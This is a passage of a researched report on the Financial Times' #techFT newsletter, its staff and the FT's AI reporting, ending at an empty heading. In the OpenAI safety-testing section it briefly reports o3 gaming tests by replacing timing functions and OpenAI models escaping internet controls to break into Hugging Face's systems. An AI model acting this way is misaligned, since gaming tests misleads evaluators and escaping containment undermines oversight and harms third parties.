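# techFT, the Financial Times daily technology newsletter

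## What #techFT is and how it began

The Financial Times (FT) launched #techFT in November 2015 as a daily email newsletter about technology. Journalists curated it, selecting, summarising and commenting on the stories, whereas an automated email only lists the latest headlines. The last dated mention of #techFT is from July 2020, and it is uncertain whether it still appears.

The FT is a London business daily founded in 1888. The Japanese media company Nikkei agreed to buy it in July 2015, about three months before the first #techFT went out, and still owns it. Much of its income comes from subscriptions, and its website, FT.com, has a paywall, which limits articles to people who pay.

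The best guide to the FT's present size is a set of unaudited internal figures that Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism, saw in 2026. Tobitt (2026), in *Financial Times grows business to record revenue of £566m for 2025*, reported that group revenue rose 5 per cent in 2025 and operating profit reached £51.8 million. The main newspaper and website had 1.62 million paying readers that year, 1.47 million of them digital subscribers, and the FT now puts the total at 1.9 million. The company also claims that about 3.5 million people pay for its content and events, but that number includes customers of 17 specialist brands and FT conference attendees.

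These figures are for the FT as a business. There is no public readership figure for #techFT. The communications firm Cognito noted in *What to know about Financial Times newsletters* (2021) that the FT did not publish subscriber numbers for individual newsletters.

### The launch at Web Summit

The first issue went out on Monday, 2 November 2015, in the week of Web Summit, a technology conference in Dublin that expected 30,000 people. The FT was a global media partner of the event, and InPublishing's *FT launches #techFT newsletter* (2015) lists what else it launched or previewed alongside the newsletter. A new Facebook group, Tech Meets Money, let entrepreneurs and investors swap advice. The space where startups met investors became the "FT Investor Lounge", and visitors could preview the next FT website there. They also got free access to FT.com during the conference.

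This looks like a pitch to people who might not already read the FT. Andrew Jack, then the FT's head of curated content, said the newsletter was meant to serve the many existing readers interested in technology "and to attract many new ones".

The FT timed #techFT for the start of the working day on the US West Coast, which is late afternoon in London. An editor in Europe could therefore include all of the day's news from Asia and most of it from Europe. The timing suited a London newspaper that wanted readers in Silicon Valley.

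The FT promised the latest news and trends in technology, digital media and telecoms. Its announcement described the intended readers both as "today's tech leaders", who would want to know what had happened in their own industry, and as senior decision makers "in all sectors". The second group is much wider and closer to the FT's ordinary reader. It includes bankers and retailers who have no special interest in technology but need to know which developments will affect their business.

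Each issue was to combine the newsletter's own commentary and analysis with the best work of FT correspondents around the world and links to good coverage in other outlets. A busy reader who trusts one email to cover the whole field has less need of any other, which gives a subscription publisher a reason to link to rivals even though it does not gain directly when readers visit their sites. Jack similarly described FT newsletters as an expert guide to essential reading. These details come from the FT's own launch publicity, so they are good evidence of what the company intended but weaker evidence of what subscribers received.

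The FT had some reason for confidence in #techFT. It already ran the newsletters FirstFT, Free Lunch, Opening Quote and UKPolitics, and it told InPublishing that FirstFT readers visited FT.com up to 50 per cent more often after they signed up, though that figure is a maximum, not an average.

### How FT newsletters earn their keep

A newspaper with a paywall can use an email newsletter to attract new subscribers or to give existing ones a reason to stay.

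The FT did both. The clearest early account is Digiday's *Why The Financial Times’ newsletters aren’t for everyone*, which is undated but must come from 2016, because it counts Brexit Briefing and White House Countdown among that year's launches. At that point, nine FT newsletters were free to anyone who registered with the site. These carried less original writing and relied on links to stories behind the paywall, which led some readers to subscribe. Another eight newsletters went only to subscribers. These had much more original content, and people could read them in full in their inbox. The FT did not need these readers to click on anything because they had already paid.

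The FT also used premium-only newsletters to encourage existing subscribers to upgrade. A standard digital subscription cost $249 a year, while the most expensive package, premium digital with the printed paper, cost up to $612. "We've redoubled around premium to get people to upgrade," Jack told Digiday. The FT was about to start another premium newsletter, a daily note on Wall Street by the investment commentator John Authers.

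The FT claimed more than 750,000 opens a week across its eight subscriber-only newsletters, with open rates (the share of delivered emails that people open) of 25 to 50 per cent. The average for media newsletters was then 38.5 per cent, according to the email company MailChimp. The weekly total counts opens rather than people, so it could include the same subscriber many times. These historical figures are for the group of newsletters rather than #techFT itself, and the weekly total excludes #techFT if it was one of the free titles.

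Even the FT had trouble working out what a newsletter was worth. It could credit the newsletter when someone clicked through from an email and subscribed immediately, but most people subscribe after many prompts. Jack called the advertising income "significant" without giving a number, and advertisers had no independent auditor to tell them how many people were reading.

Later figures better show whether newsletters help the FT keep subscribers. *How Substack has helped FT persuade readers to pay for email newsletters* (Tobitt, 2023) reports several that Sarah Ebner, whom the FT appointed head of newsletters in April 2021, gave at a conference. Readers on a trial subscription were 134 per cent more likely to stay if they had signed up to a newsletter, and those who paid by monthly direct debit were 54 per cent more likely. Ebner also said that 17 per cent of the subscribers whom the FT classes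 as engaged would not be engaged without newsletters. The FT's advertising department has used similar numbers to sell space. Its brochure, *Digital at the FT* (Financial Times, 2024), includes a prediction that engaged email readers will remain subscribers for a year longer than others.

People who sign up for newsletters are probably keener on the FT to begin with, and keen readers cancel less often whatever emails they get. So some, perhaps much, of the 134 per cent difference between the two groups would exist even if the FT had never sent an email.

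By early 2025 the FT had 1.6 million email subscribers, up from a little over 400,000 four years earlier, according to *FT head of newsletters on how title quadrupled email subscribers* (Ponsford, 2025). About half of its newsletters were free in 2016, but by 2025 only five were, alongside 16 premium newsletters and 17 for all paying subscribers. The FT also had a couple of email courses and 11 automated emails. The free newsletters were still meant to win paying readers. Ebner judged them by traffic and by how many readers went on to pay, and started one, Editor's Digest, purely to turn registered users into subscribers.

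Ebner also described a change in how newsletters are written. Publishers at first saw them as a way to drive traffic, and often gave them to junior staff as an extra chore. The FT's most successful newsletters are now built around a well-known writer and contain material that appears nowhere else. #techFT, as the FT described it in 2015, was somewhere between the two, because it promised commentary of its own but much of its value lay in the selection and the links.

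### Was #techFT free?

#techFT was probably free at first, though no source states it. Jack's hope of attracting new readers makes most sense if people without a subscription could sign up. The links to FT stories also fit a free newsletter meant partly to bring people to the paywall. However, the FT promised "sharp commentary and analysis", the sort of thing it later reserved for paying readers.

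The Digiday article names Best of Lex, Brexit Briefing and Opening Quote as subscriber titles but does not say whether #techFT was free or for subscribers only. The FT had nine free newsletters and eight paid ones, so the numbers alone make it only slightly more likely that #techFT was free. An answer for 2016 would not hold for later years, because the FT was moving its effort towards subscribers at the time.

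### #fintechFT and #techAsia

The FT used the same style of name twice more. The first was #fintechFT, a newsletter on financial technology, which it launched in 2016, the year after #techFT. The subject suited a newspaper with so many readers in banks, and the launch suggests the FT thought there was room for a narrower newsletter alongside the general technology one.

The second was #techAsia, a weekly that the FT and its sister publication, the Nikkei Asian Review, announced in July 2020. *FT starts new tech newsletter for Asia* (Roush, 2020) described it as a briefing on technology trends in Asia with a "Best of Comment" section and three editions, one of them in Japanese. It replaced Tech Scroll Asia, the first newsletter to carry both the FT and Nikkei names. James Kynge, then the FT's global China editor, said readers were fascinated by Asia's relationship with the rest of the world,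 "particularly when it comes to the role of tech".

#techFT came out of a conference partnership and an effort to reach California, while the later #techAsia drew on Nikkei and gave the FT a technology briefing from the Asian side of the Pacific. #techAsia was free to join, at least for a while. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of FT Tech Tonic* reproduces the notes to a 15 March 2021 episode of the FT podcast, which offer listeners a free sign-up. This is only weak evidence that #techFT was also free, because the FT set the terms of each newsletter separately.

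### Does it still appear?

The last public mention of #techFT is in the announcement of #techAsia. On 29 July 2020 Roush wrote that the FT "has other tech-focused newsletters, including #techFT and #fintechFT". The present tense is decent evidence that #techFT was still running that summer, nearly five years after its launch, but Roush did not say whether it was still a daily.

Less than a year later, in June 2021, Cognito counted 26 curated FT newsletters. It thought the range had grown rather haphazardly and that Ebner might tidy it up, which suggested the FT might cut some titles. Cognito's article discusses many of the newsletters but doesn't mention #techFT, though Cognito was picking out favourites rather than listing them all.

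The strongest evidence is more recent. The Financial Times' *Digital at the FT* (2026), a later edition of the advertising brochure, lists 38 newsletters, but not #techFT, #fintechFT or #techAsia. The list is broad enough to include Breaking News, a digest for schools, a fashion newsletter and three regional editions of FirstFT. It would be odd for the company to leave a daily technology briefing out of a brochure meant to sell advertising to technology companies, among others.

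It would be odd, but possible, for the brochure to omit a newsletter that is important to the FT. Its list also leaves out The AI Shift, an FT newsletter that won the prizes for best technology newsletter and best launch in Media Voices' *WINNERS 2026* (2026), although the brochure may have gone to press too early to include it. The list shows what advertisers can buy, so a newsletter without advertising would not appear on it.

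#techFT has probably closed, or continues under a name that no longer connects it with the original. The change in FT strategy may explain this, since the newsletters Ebner singled out as most successful were not daily round-ups with links to other outlets. But FirstFT, a briefing of much the same type, survived, which weakens this explanation. No dated notice of a closure, a new name or a new frequency settles the matter. #techFT ran from November 2015 until at least July 2020, and there is no good reason to call it a current daily.

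## The editors and reporters behind the newsletter

Andrew Jack is the only person the FT named when it launched #techFT, but he probably did not write it. He was head of curated content and ran the team responsible for newsletters of this kind. The FT did not name the newsletter's writers in the launch notice, which InPublishing printed, or in an announcement about its technology coverage three years later, which mentioned #techFT.

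Jack had worked for the FT since 1990, as a correspondent in Paris and Moscow, a pharmaceutical industry reporter and deputy editor of the analysis section. None of these was a technology job, and his role in newsletters was to organise how stories were chosen. The Reuters Institute's *Andrew Jack* describes his team as a global group of journalists who worked through email, apps, social media and posts on the FT's site.

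The team already had a model in FirstFT, the general briefing the FT relaunched in autumn 2014. FirstFT's editors picked stories by hand for traders and other early risers, rather than letting software tailor the selection to each reader. "We're trying to become a neutral judge," Jack said in Digiday's *The FT doubles down on its newsletter — and aggregation*.

Roush (2015), who founded the trade site Talking Biz News, reported that the FT had also spent months analysing what readers valued in emails, studied rival products and done market research before and after it launched FirstFT. By September 2015 FirstFT had more than 40,000 reads a day, although some people opened it more than once. #techFT came out less than six weeks after Roush's article, so its editors probably used what the FT had learned. But the research was about a general news briefing, and a technology newsletter might need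 something different.

The FT staffs its newsletters in more than one way. Cognito found in 2021 that specialist reporters wrote some of them. The mergers and acquisitions team produced Due Diligence, and a different correspondent wrote Trade Secrets each day, from cities such as Seoul, Washington and Brussels. Other newsletters mostly repackaged FT stories under introductory text, which a general newsletter editor can do for many subjects. Gordon Smith, for example, writes the FirstFT Americas briefing and edits weekly emails on careers, climate change and US politics, according to Publisher Newsletters' *Gordon Smith, Financial Times*. #techFT promised daily commentary, which suggests its writer knew the technology industry well, but that is only a guess.

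Jack later became the FT's global education editor. He still oversees two newsletters, FT Schools Digest and Business School Insider, according to INSEAD's *Andrew Jack*. Sarah Ebner became head of newsletters in 2021. By 2025 she had the broader title of director of editorial growth and engagement, according to Brooker's *Financial Times launches first Substack newsletter to target younger readers* (2025). It is not known whether #techFT was among the newsletters she inherited.

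### The technology desk in 2018

The FT's own technology reporters wrote much of what #techFT linked to. On 1 October 2018 the FT brought them together in what InPublishing reported was its "first vertical team", meaning its first team dedicated to a single subject.

ResponseSource's *Financial Times boosts global technology coverage* lists the team but gives no year. The FT said at the time that its correspondent Tim Bradshaw would return from California later that year, and his SXSW London speaker biography, *Tim Bradshaw*, dates his return to 2018.

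| Base | Journalists | Job |
|---|---|---|
| London | Malcolm Moore | Technology news editor, leading the editing team |
| London | Tim Bradshaw | Global technology correspondent, covering Silicon Valley, Europe and Asia |
| London | Madhumita Murgia | European technology correspondent, covering AI, innovation and the effect of technology on society |
| London | Aliya Ram | European technology companies and venture capital |
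| London | Lauren Fedor | Creative producer |
| Brussels | Mehreen Khan, Rochelle Toplensky | Regulation |
| Washington | Not yet appointed | Regulation |
| Silicon Valley | Richard Waters | US West Coast editor, leading a team of reporters |
| Hong Kong | Ravi Mattu | Deputy Asia news editor, steering technology coverage in the region |
| Hong Kong | Louise Lucas | Chinese technology |
| Beijing | Yuan Yang, Emily Feng | Chinese technology, in support of Lucas |
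| Taiwan | Kathrin Hille | Supply chains and Asian technology |
| Tokyo | Kana Inagaki, Leo Lewis | Support for the Asian coverage |

The main change was that Moore, previously UK news editor, and his London team would commission and edit all of the FT's technology coverage, wherever the reporter was. The FT also gave technology its own section on the homepage and in the app. Mattu also had experience editing technology coverage. The World Bank's *Ravi Mattu*, a biography from about 2018, gives his title as tech editor.

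AI had a modest place in this plan. The FT said it would broaden its reporting on innovation "in areas like fintech, AI, cybersecurity, transportation and healthcare", but Murgia was the only reporter whose listed duties mentioned AI, and she had two other large subjects to cover. Regulation, by contrast, had two reporters in Brussels and a third post about to open in Washington. Lionel Barber, then the FT's editor, justified the new team by the importance of technology in general, which he said "permeates all areas of our lives". The FT did not yet have a reporter working only on AI, though anyone covering Silicon Valley in 2018 had to write about it.

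#techFT comes at the end of the announcement. The FT said that commentators including Rana Foroohar, John Gapper and John Thornhill would continue to examine how technology affects business, "alongside products such as Tech Tonic and the daily #techFT newsletter". (Thornhill, the FT's innovation editor, hosts the Tech Tonic podcast and writes a column on technology, according to a profile by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.) This shows that #techFT was still a daily nearly three years after its launch.

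It also links the newsletter to the technology desk, but only loosely. Moore ran the desk, but that alone does not make him the editor of #techFT. If his team did edit all technology coverage, that may have included the newsletter, but it is just as possible that Jack's team kept producing the email and took its stories from the desk.

### AI moves up the desk

The appointments below all came after the last dated mention of #techFT, so they are evidence about the FT's technology reporting, not the newsletter.

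Murad Ahmed became technology news editor in January 2022. He had previously led a team of sports business reporters on the sports desk and helped found Scoreboard, a weekly newsletter on the business of sport. Roush (2022) noted in *Ahmed’s named FT’s tech news editor* that he had joined the FT in 2014 as European technology correspondent and had covered the technology industry for eight years.

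OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months into Ahmed's time in the job. About ten weeks later, in February 2023, the FT made Murgia its first AI editor. Roula Khalaf, who had succeeded Barber as editor of the FT, called AI "a transformative, cross-cutting technology that requires a singular focus". The timing suggests that ChatGPT was a major reason for the appointment, though Khalaf's statement did not mention it. Tobitt (2023) noted in *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech* that, in the previous week, Google and Microsoft's Bing had both announced plans for AI in search.

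Murgia's new title made her the FT's lead correspondent on AI, since an "editor" at a newspaper can be a senior writer. She covered the business, companies, policy and science of AI, and still reported to the technology desk but could write for any part of the paper. Roush (2023) reports in *FT appoints Murgia as its artificial intelligence editor* that she was also to develop coverage with Ahmed and help other reporters, above all those in San Francisco, as AI reached their industries. She also covered surveillance, data privacy and technology regulation, according to SXSW London's *Madhumita Murgia*. Five years earlier AI had been one of three subjects in her job, and now she covered the others mainly where they involved AI.

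Stephen Morris succeeded Waters as head of the San Francisco bureau in March 2024. Waters had run the bureau since 2002 and became technology writer-at-large. Morris took on coverage of Alphabet, Microsoft, Tesla, the chip industry, quantum computing, robotics and AI. The FT had appointed an AI editor a year earlier. Roush (2024), in *FT expands its San Francisco operation*, reported that the FT wanted more coverage of technology companies, venture capital and the overlap between technology and finance.

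Melissa Heikkilä joined the Financial Times as AI correspondent in January 2025 from MIT Technology Review, where she had been senior reporter for AI since May 2022. Before that she covered AI for Politico Europe, Talking Biz News reported. Cristina Criddle, a former BBC technology reporter, is also an AI correspondent, based in San Francisco, according to HubSpot's *Cristina Criddle*, an undated speaker biography. No dated source confirms that either of them still holds the job at the end of 2026.

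Most of the San Francisco reporters still cover specific companies. The FT hired Michael Acton to cover Apple in November 2023 (Roush, *FT hires Acton to cover Apple*, 2023). Rafe Uddin moved to San Francisco in January 2025 to cover Amazon, Microsoft, Uber, Oracle and Salesforce (Roush, *FT’s Uddin to cover Amazon, Microsoft*, 2025). Patrick McGee, who had also covered Apple, left the staff at the end of 2025 to become a features contributor (Roush, *FT tech reporter McGee to become contributor*, 2025).

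In an undated job advertisement, *San Francisco Correspondent*, the Financial Times sought a reporter to lead coverage of Meta, build sources inside the company and work with FT reporters on technology, finance and deals around the world. Neither the advertisement's summary nor Uddin's list of companies mentions AI, but reporters covering Meta or Microsoft now have to write about it constantly. Counting the job titles with "AI" in them would therefore understate how much of the desk's work is about AI.

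George Hammond became West Coast deputy bureau chief in April 2026 and kept his beat of venture capital and AI, according to *FT taps Hammond as West Coast deputy bureau chief* (Roush, 2026). He had previously covered property and worked as Asia finance reporter, a natural background for covering investment in AI companies and a very different one from Heikkilä's.

### The new editors in late 2026

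In October 2026, Lachlan Cartwright of the media newsletter Breaker reported that Ahmed would leave the desk to become global media editor, and Roush (2026) relayed the report in *FT poaches from the WSJ, makes changes*. Six weeks later, on 17 November, Roush (2026) reported in *FT promotes Murgia to tech and AI news editor* that Murgia would oversee the FT's technology and AI news around the world. Her promotion fits well with Cartwright's report, which was not an announcement by the FT.

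Moore and Ahmed had both been "technology news editor". The FT has now put AI in the title of the person in charge and given the job to Murgia, who had covered AI for the paper since at least 2018. Her appointment is better evidence of the FT's emphasis on AI than the new title, which is easy to change, because the FT could have picked an editor with a background in companies or markets. The FT has not published how many of its reporters work on AI or how many stories they write.

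Roush did not report who would replace Murgia as AI editor. If the FT leaves that post empty, it will no longer have a senior writer who covers only AI, and Murgia will have to oversee AI along with phones, chips, social media and the rest of technology. The FT may think AI no longer needs a separate lead because so many of its technology reporters already cover it.

Murgia's deputy, Dan Stewart, came from outside the desk. He became deputy technology news editor the same week, according to Roush (2026) in *FT taps Stewart as deputy tech news editor*. He had been deputy head of longform, commissioning and editing the FT's Big Read page, investigations and visual projects, and before that he was international editor of Time magazine. He has more recent commissioning experience than Murgia, who had worked as an editor at Wired and the Telegraph but whose previous FT jobs were all writing jobs.

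## AI scoops from the FT and how the newsletter relates to them

The FT published a run of AI scoops in 2025 and 2026, but no source shows that #techFT, which may have closed by then, carried any of them. The scoops are therefore evidence about the FT's wider reporting, though they indicate what an FT technology newsletter could draw on.

### From the reporter to the inbox

A reporter gets a story from people or documents, the technology desk edits it, and the FT publishes it behind the paywall. A newsletter can then summarise the story, comment on it and link to it. Other outlets either confirm the story with their own reporting or repeat it and credit the FT.

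The evidence only partly shows how #techFT related to the FT's AI scoops. According to the launch notice in InPublishing, the newsletter would carry "the best FT writing", which would surely include a scoop by one of the FT's own technology reporters. The desk's role is clear from 2018 onwards, because Malcolm Moore's team took over the editing that year. The rest is inference from the newsletter's format. No public account explains how its editors chose stories or whether they knew about a scoop before it came out.

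The newsletter would often have been late with the news itself. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) repeated an FT scoop at 6.56am in New York, or 3.56am in San Francisco. If #techFT was still arriving at the start of the Californian working day, a reader there could have read the main point in Semafor hours earlier, and the newsletter would have needed to add commentary or detail.

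Some FT articles also appear in full outside the paywall because partners republish them. The Irish Times ran the FT's story on the EU AI Act, and the Singaporean broadcaster CNA carried Murgia's *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026), a commentary rather than a scoop. Outlets that only repeat an FT story usually credit the newspaper but not the reporter.

### OpenAI's shortened safety tests

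On 11 April 2025 the FT reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing new models from months to days. The FT cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4, released in 2023, had gone through six months of testing. Testers had days to test o3, which was about to be released, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The FT's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

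The word "reckless" came from an unnamed person who was testing OpenAI's models at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained on the record that no law made AI companies tell the public what their models could do, and that all of them were rushing. But he had already left the company, so the claim about o3 depended on the FT's unnamed sources.

They also had two complaints about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had promised to check whether someone could adapt its models for misuse, such as making a biological weapon. This involves fine-tuning, or training a model further on specialised data, which may let it do things the standard version can't. Fine-tuning takes custom datasets and outside experts, and the FT reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. The Decoder checked OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini and found a fine-tuning result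 for GPT-4o, an older model, but none for the newer ones.

The other complaint was about checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during its development. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test a checkpoint and then release a different version. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

OpenAI defended faster testing more than it denied it, saying that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no agreed standard required fine-tuning, and said it followed best practice and was open about its methods.

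METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, soon gave the FT's report some support on the record. It said it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It expected that more effort would have revealed better performance. The Decoder put METR's evaluation at three weeks, which is far less than six months but well over "days", so the FT's figure cannot have applied to every tester.

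In three weeks, METR caught o3 cheating in about 1 to 2 per cent of its tests. In one, the model replaced the functions that timed its program, so the program seemed extremely fast while doing little or no work. Short tests can find serious problems, but the testers worried about problems that take longer to find.

### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI updated its main safety policy on 15 April 2025, four days after the FT's story. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the FT's story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated policy.

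That did not really answer the testers, who had complained about the time they had to inform decisions about releasing models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the release decisions themselves. Under it, the company does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and senior management can reject its advice.

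The larger changes came in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act. Kokotajlo's complaint that there was no law is therefore out of date, at least in California and the EU.

During an internal cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited this incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks and put its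 largest planned training run on hold, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the computing overhead of the extra safety work at 20 per cent during development.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, which OpenAI described as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". Airlines and nuclear power stations already use safety cases, but OpenAI admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI and called them "an aspirational north star".

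The release reviews are more concrete. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research in a sealed environment, use by OpenAI's staff and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, 日本時事新聞 reported. Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. Before a public release there are more evaluations, including automated attacks on the most advanced models, and outside organisations test the most capable ones. OpenAI also reviews any warnings raised during staff use to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed. This partly answers the complaint about checkpoints.

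It is less clear whether testers now have enough time. A compulsory review makes testing harder to skip, and a period of staff use gives OpenAI longer to notice problems. But 日本時事新聞 mentions no minimum testing time in its detailed account, so testers may still get only four days before a compulsory review. There is also no evidence that the FT's story led to the reviews. OpenAI said it had tightened its requirements because of the Hugging Face break-in.

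### The EU AI Act

On 7 November 2025 Barbara Moens reported in the FT that the European Commission was proposing to pause parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025) repeated the story and credited the FT, including its explanation that big technology companies and the US government had pressed for the change.

The FT's story was news because the Commission had publicly rejected a pause in July, as TechInformed pointed out. According to Nolan (2025), in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act*, the FT had seen a draft of the proposal and spoken to EU officials. *EU considers delay to landmark AI Act amid US, industry pressure* (Anadolu Agency, 2025) reported that Brussels was considering a one-year grace period. The draft would also make compliance easier for companies and give more of the enforcement to the Commission's AI office.

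A Commission spokesperson confirmed that talks were under way about delaying "targeted parts" of the law, but said the EU remained "fully behind the AI Act and its objectives", according to the Financial Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), as published in the Irish Times. Twelve days later the Commission proposed the delay, which Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) reported for Reuters in *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027*.

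The story held up well, largely because of the draft. A document can show what officials planned to do, but it is weaker evidence of their motives, so the FT had to rely more on what people told it about those.

### Anthropic's plan to sell shares

The FT reported on 2 December 2025 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to prepare for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The IPO could happen as early as 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans an IPO as early as 2026, FT reports* (2025).

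Daily Sabah's *Anthropic explores IPO plans as it contends OpenAI* (2025) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the company had not decided when or even if it would go public. This is not a denial, because a company can hire lawyers long before it decides whether to go public.

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It had not set a price or a number of shares, and it said the filing gave it "the option to go public" after the regulator's review, according to Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). The filing supports the FT's earlier reporting on Anthropic's preparations, which had given the date only as a possibility.

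### Smuggled Nvidia chips

The FT's report of 24 July 2025 that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced AI chips into China in the three months after the US tightened its export controls is harder to check. In April, the US had restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. By May, Chinese distributors were selling the more powerful B200, which the US had already barred from export to China, to companies that supply data centres, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025).

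BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025) reported that the FT based its story on sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals. The $1 billion figure is an estimate from the contracts, and nobody outside the trade has counted the chips.

This scoop met the strongest resistance of the group. Nvidia told the FT there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to PC Gamer, and told Reuters that building data centres with smuggled products was inefficient. The FT said it had found no evidence that Nvidia was involved in the sales or knew about them. Two months earlier, when Anthropic warned of smuggling worth hundreds of millions of dollars, an Nvidia spokesperson had dismissed its stories of chips hidden in fake "baby bumps" or packed with live lobsters as "tall tales".

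Nvidia has a commercial reason to play down smuggling, and Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, was not neutral either. Other evidence supports the FT's reporting. The research group Epoch AI notes that the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and The Information had all found widespread smuggling in 2024, and that US prosecutors have since indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro. So there is little doubt that the trade exists and is large, but none of this confirms the FT's figure for those three months.

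### Google DeepMind

In early April 2025 the FT reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the story to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The lab introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. It also held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

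One current researcher told the FT they could not imagine the lab now publishing "the transformer papers". In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and rivals including OpenAI built their products on it.

Seven current and former DeepMind employees make a strong case that the lab's scientists found it harder to publish. Their accounts are less useful for judging how much research the public has lost, since outsiders can't see the papers DeepMind held back. No published document has settled the matter.

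A later scoop about the same lab used a method that is easier to check. On 29 July 2026 the FT reported that Google had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors within a year. AlphaFold is the Nobel-winning system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The FT relied on its own analysis of job moves and on people familiar with the matter, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. The papers list their authors, so another reporter could try to repeat the count, but Google's reasons for moving them are harder to establish from outside.

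### How far to trust unnamed sources

People at AI companies may lose their jobs if they talk to a reporter, so a newspaper that insisted on naming its sources would miss many of these stories. But readers cannot judge a source they know nothing about. Although the FT presumably knew who its sources were, "eight people familiar with the matter" could mean eight testers who had only a few days with o3, or two testers and six people who heard about it from them. Sources' motives matter too, since testers naturally want more time and a chip dealer may exaggerate how much he sells.

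None of these stories has since proved wrong, but that is only weak evidence that the FT's unnamed sources are reliable. Other outlets are more likely to repeat a strong story than a weak one, and reports about a company's private decisions may never be confirmed or disproved.

Repetition can also make a story look better supported than it is. Semafor, City AM and The Decoder all relied on the same eight people when they reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time. City AM and The Decoder both opened by stating the cut as a fact and credited the FT only later. A newsletter that reduces a scoop to two sentences could easily do the same, and its readers would have to click through to the article to tell whether the scoop came from a leaked document or an anonymous complaint.

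## How the FT frames the AI industry and AI policy

The FT aimed #techFT at people who make business decisions, and they are especially interested in strategy, funding and regulation. A retailer choosing an AI supplier, for example, needs to know which companies will last, what their products will cost and whether a new law will interfere with its plans. Editors can more easily leave out stories about harm to people who neither buy AI nor invest in it.

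No outside publication seems to have described an issue of #techFT in any detail, so it is unknown whether its editors chose stories this way. The evidence about framing (what a story is about, whose interests it follows and what it treats as consequences) comes from the FT's wider coverage, nearly all of it published after the last dated mention of the newsletter.

### Companies, investors and governments

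The FT frames AI most plainly as a contest between companies in AI Labs, a 2026 series on its podcast Tech Tonic, with an episode each on Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta. In the episode notes on *FT Tech Tonic*, the FT asks which of the five will come out on top. Several episodes each focus on one man: Sam Altman, who "may make or break OpenAI"; Elon Musk, who wants AI in space; and Mark Zuckerberg, who is making a "$100bn gamble".

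Competition explains a lot about these companies. The FT's sources blamed it for OpenAI's shorter safety tests in 2025. But a series about who is winning gives less attention to whether the companies should be racing at all.

The FT also treats AI as an investment question. Early in 2025 Murgia presented two episodes on whether generative AI would ever make money. One was about the search for a "killer app", a use valuable enough to give investors a return, and whether part of the problem was that employees weren't using the tools. The other was about what DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up with a model that could rival the best American ones, meant for AI companies with enormous valuations. About a year later the podcast covered the subject again in "Inside the AI bubble".

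An earlier episode, "China's AI 'Sputnik moment'", also from early 2025, had covered DeepSeek too. Its title compares a private company's product to the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 alarmed the United States, which makes the news a matter of power between states. The later episode treated the same news as a story about share prices.

The best example of how the FT frames regulation is its November 2025 story on the AI Act, which attributed the proposed pause to pressure from technology companies and the US government. An earlier podcast episode, "The EU vs Big Tech", had a similar conflict in its title, and its guest was a former Meta lobbyist who had become a member of the European Parliament. This framing is useful to a company that has to plan for the rules, but probably less useful to someone who wants to know what the rules would protect people from.

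### How much room safety gets

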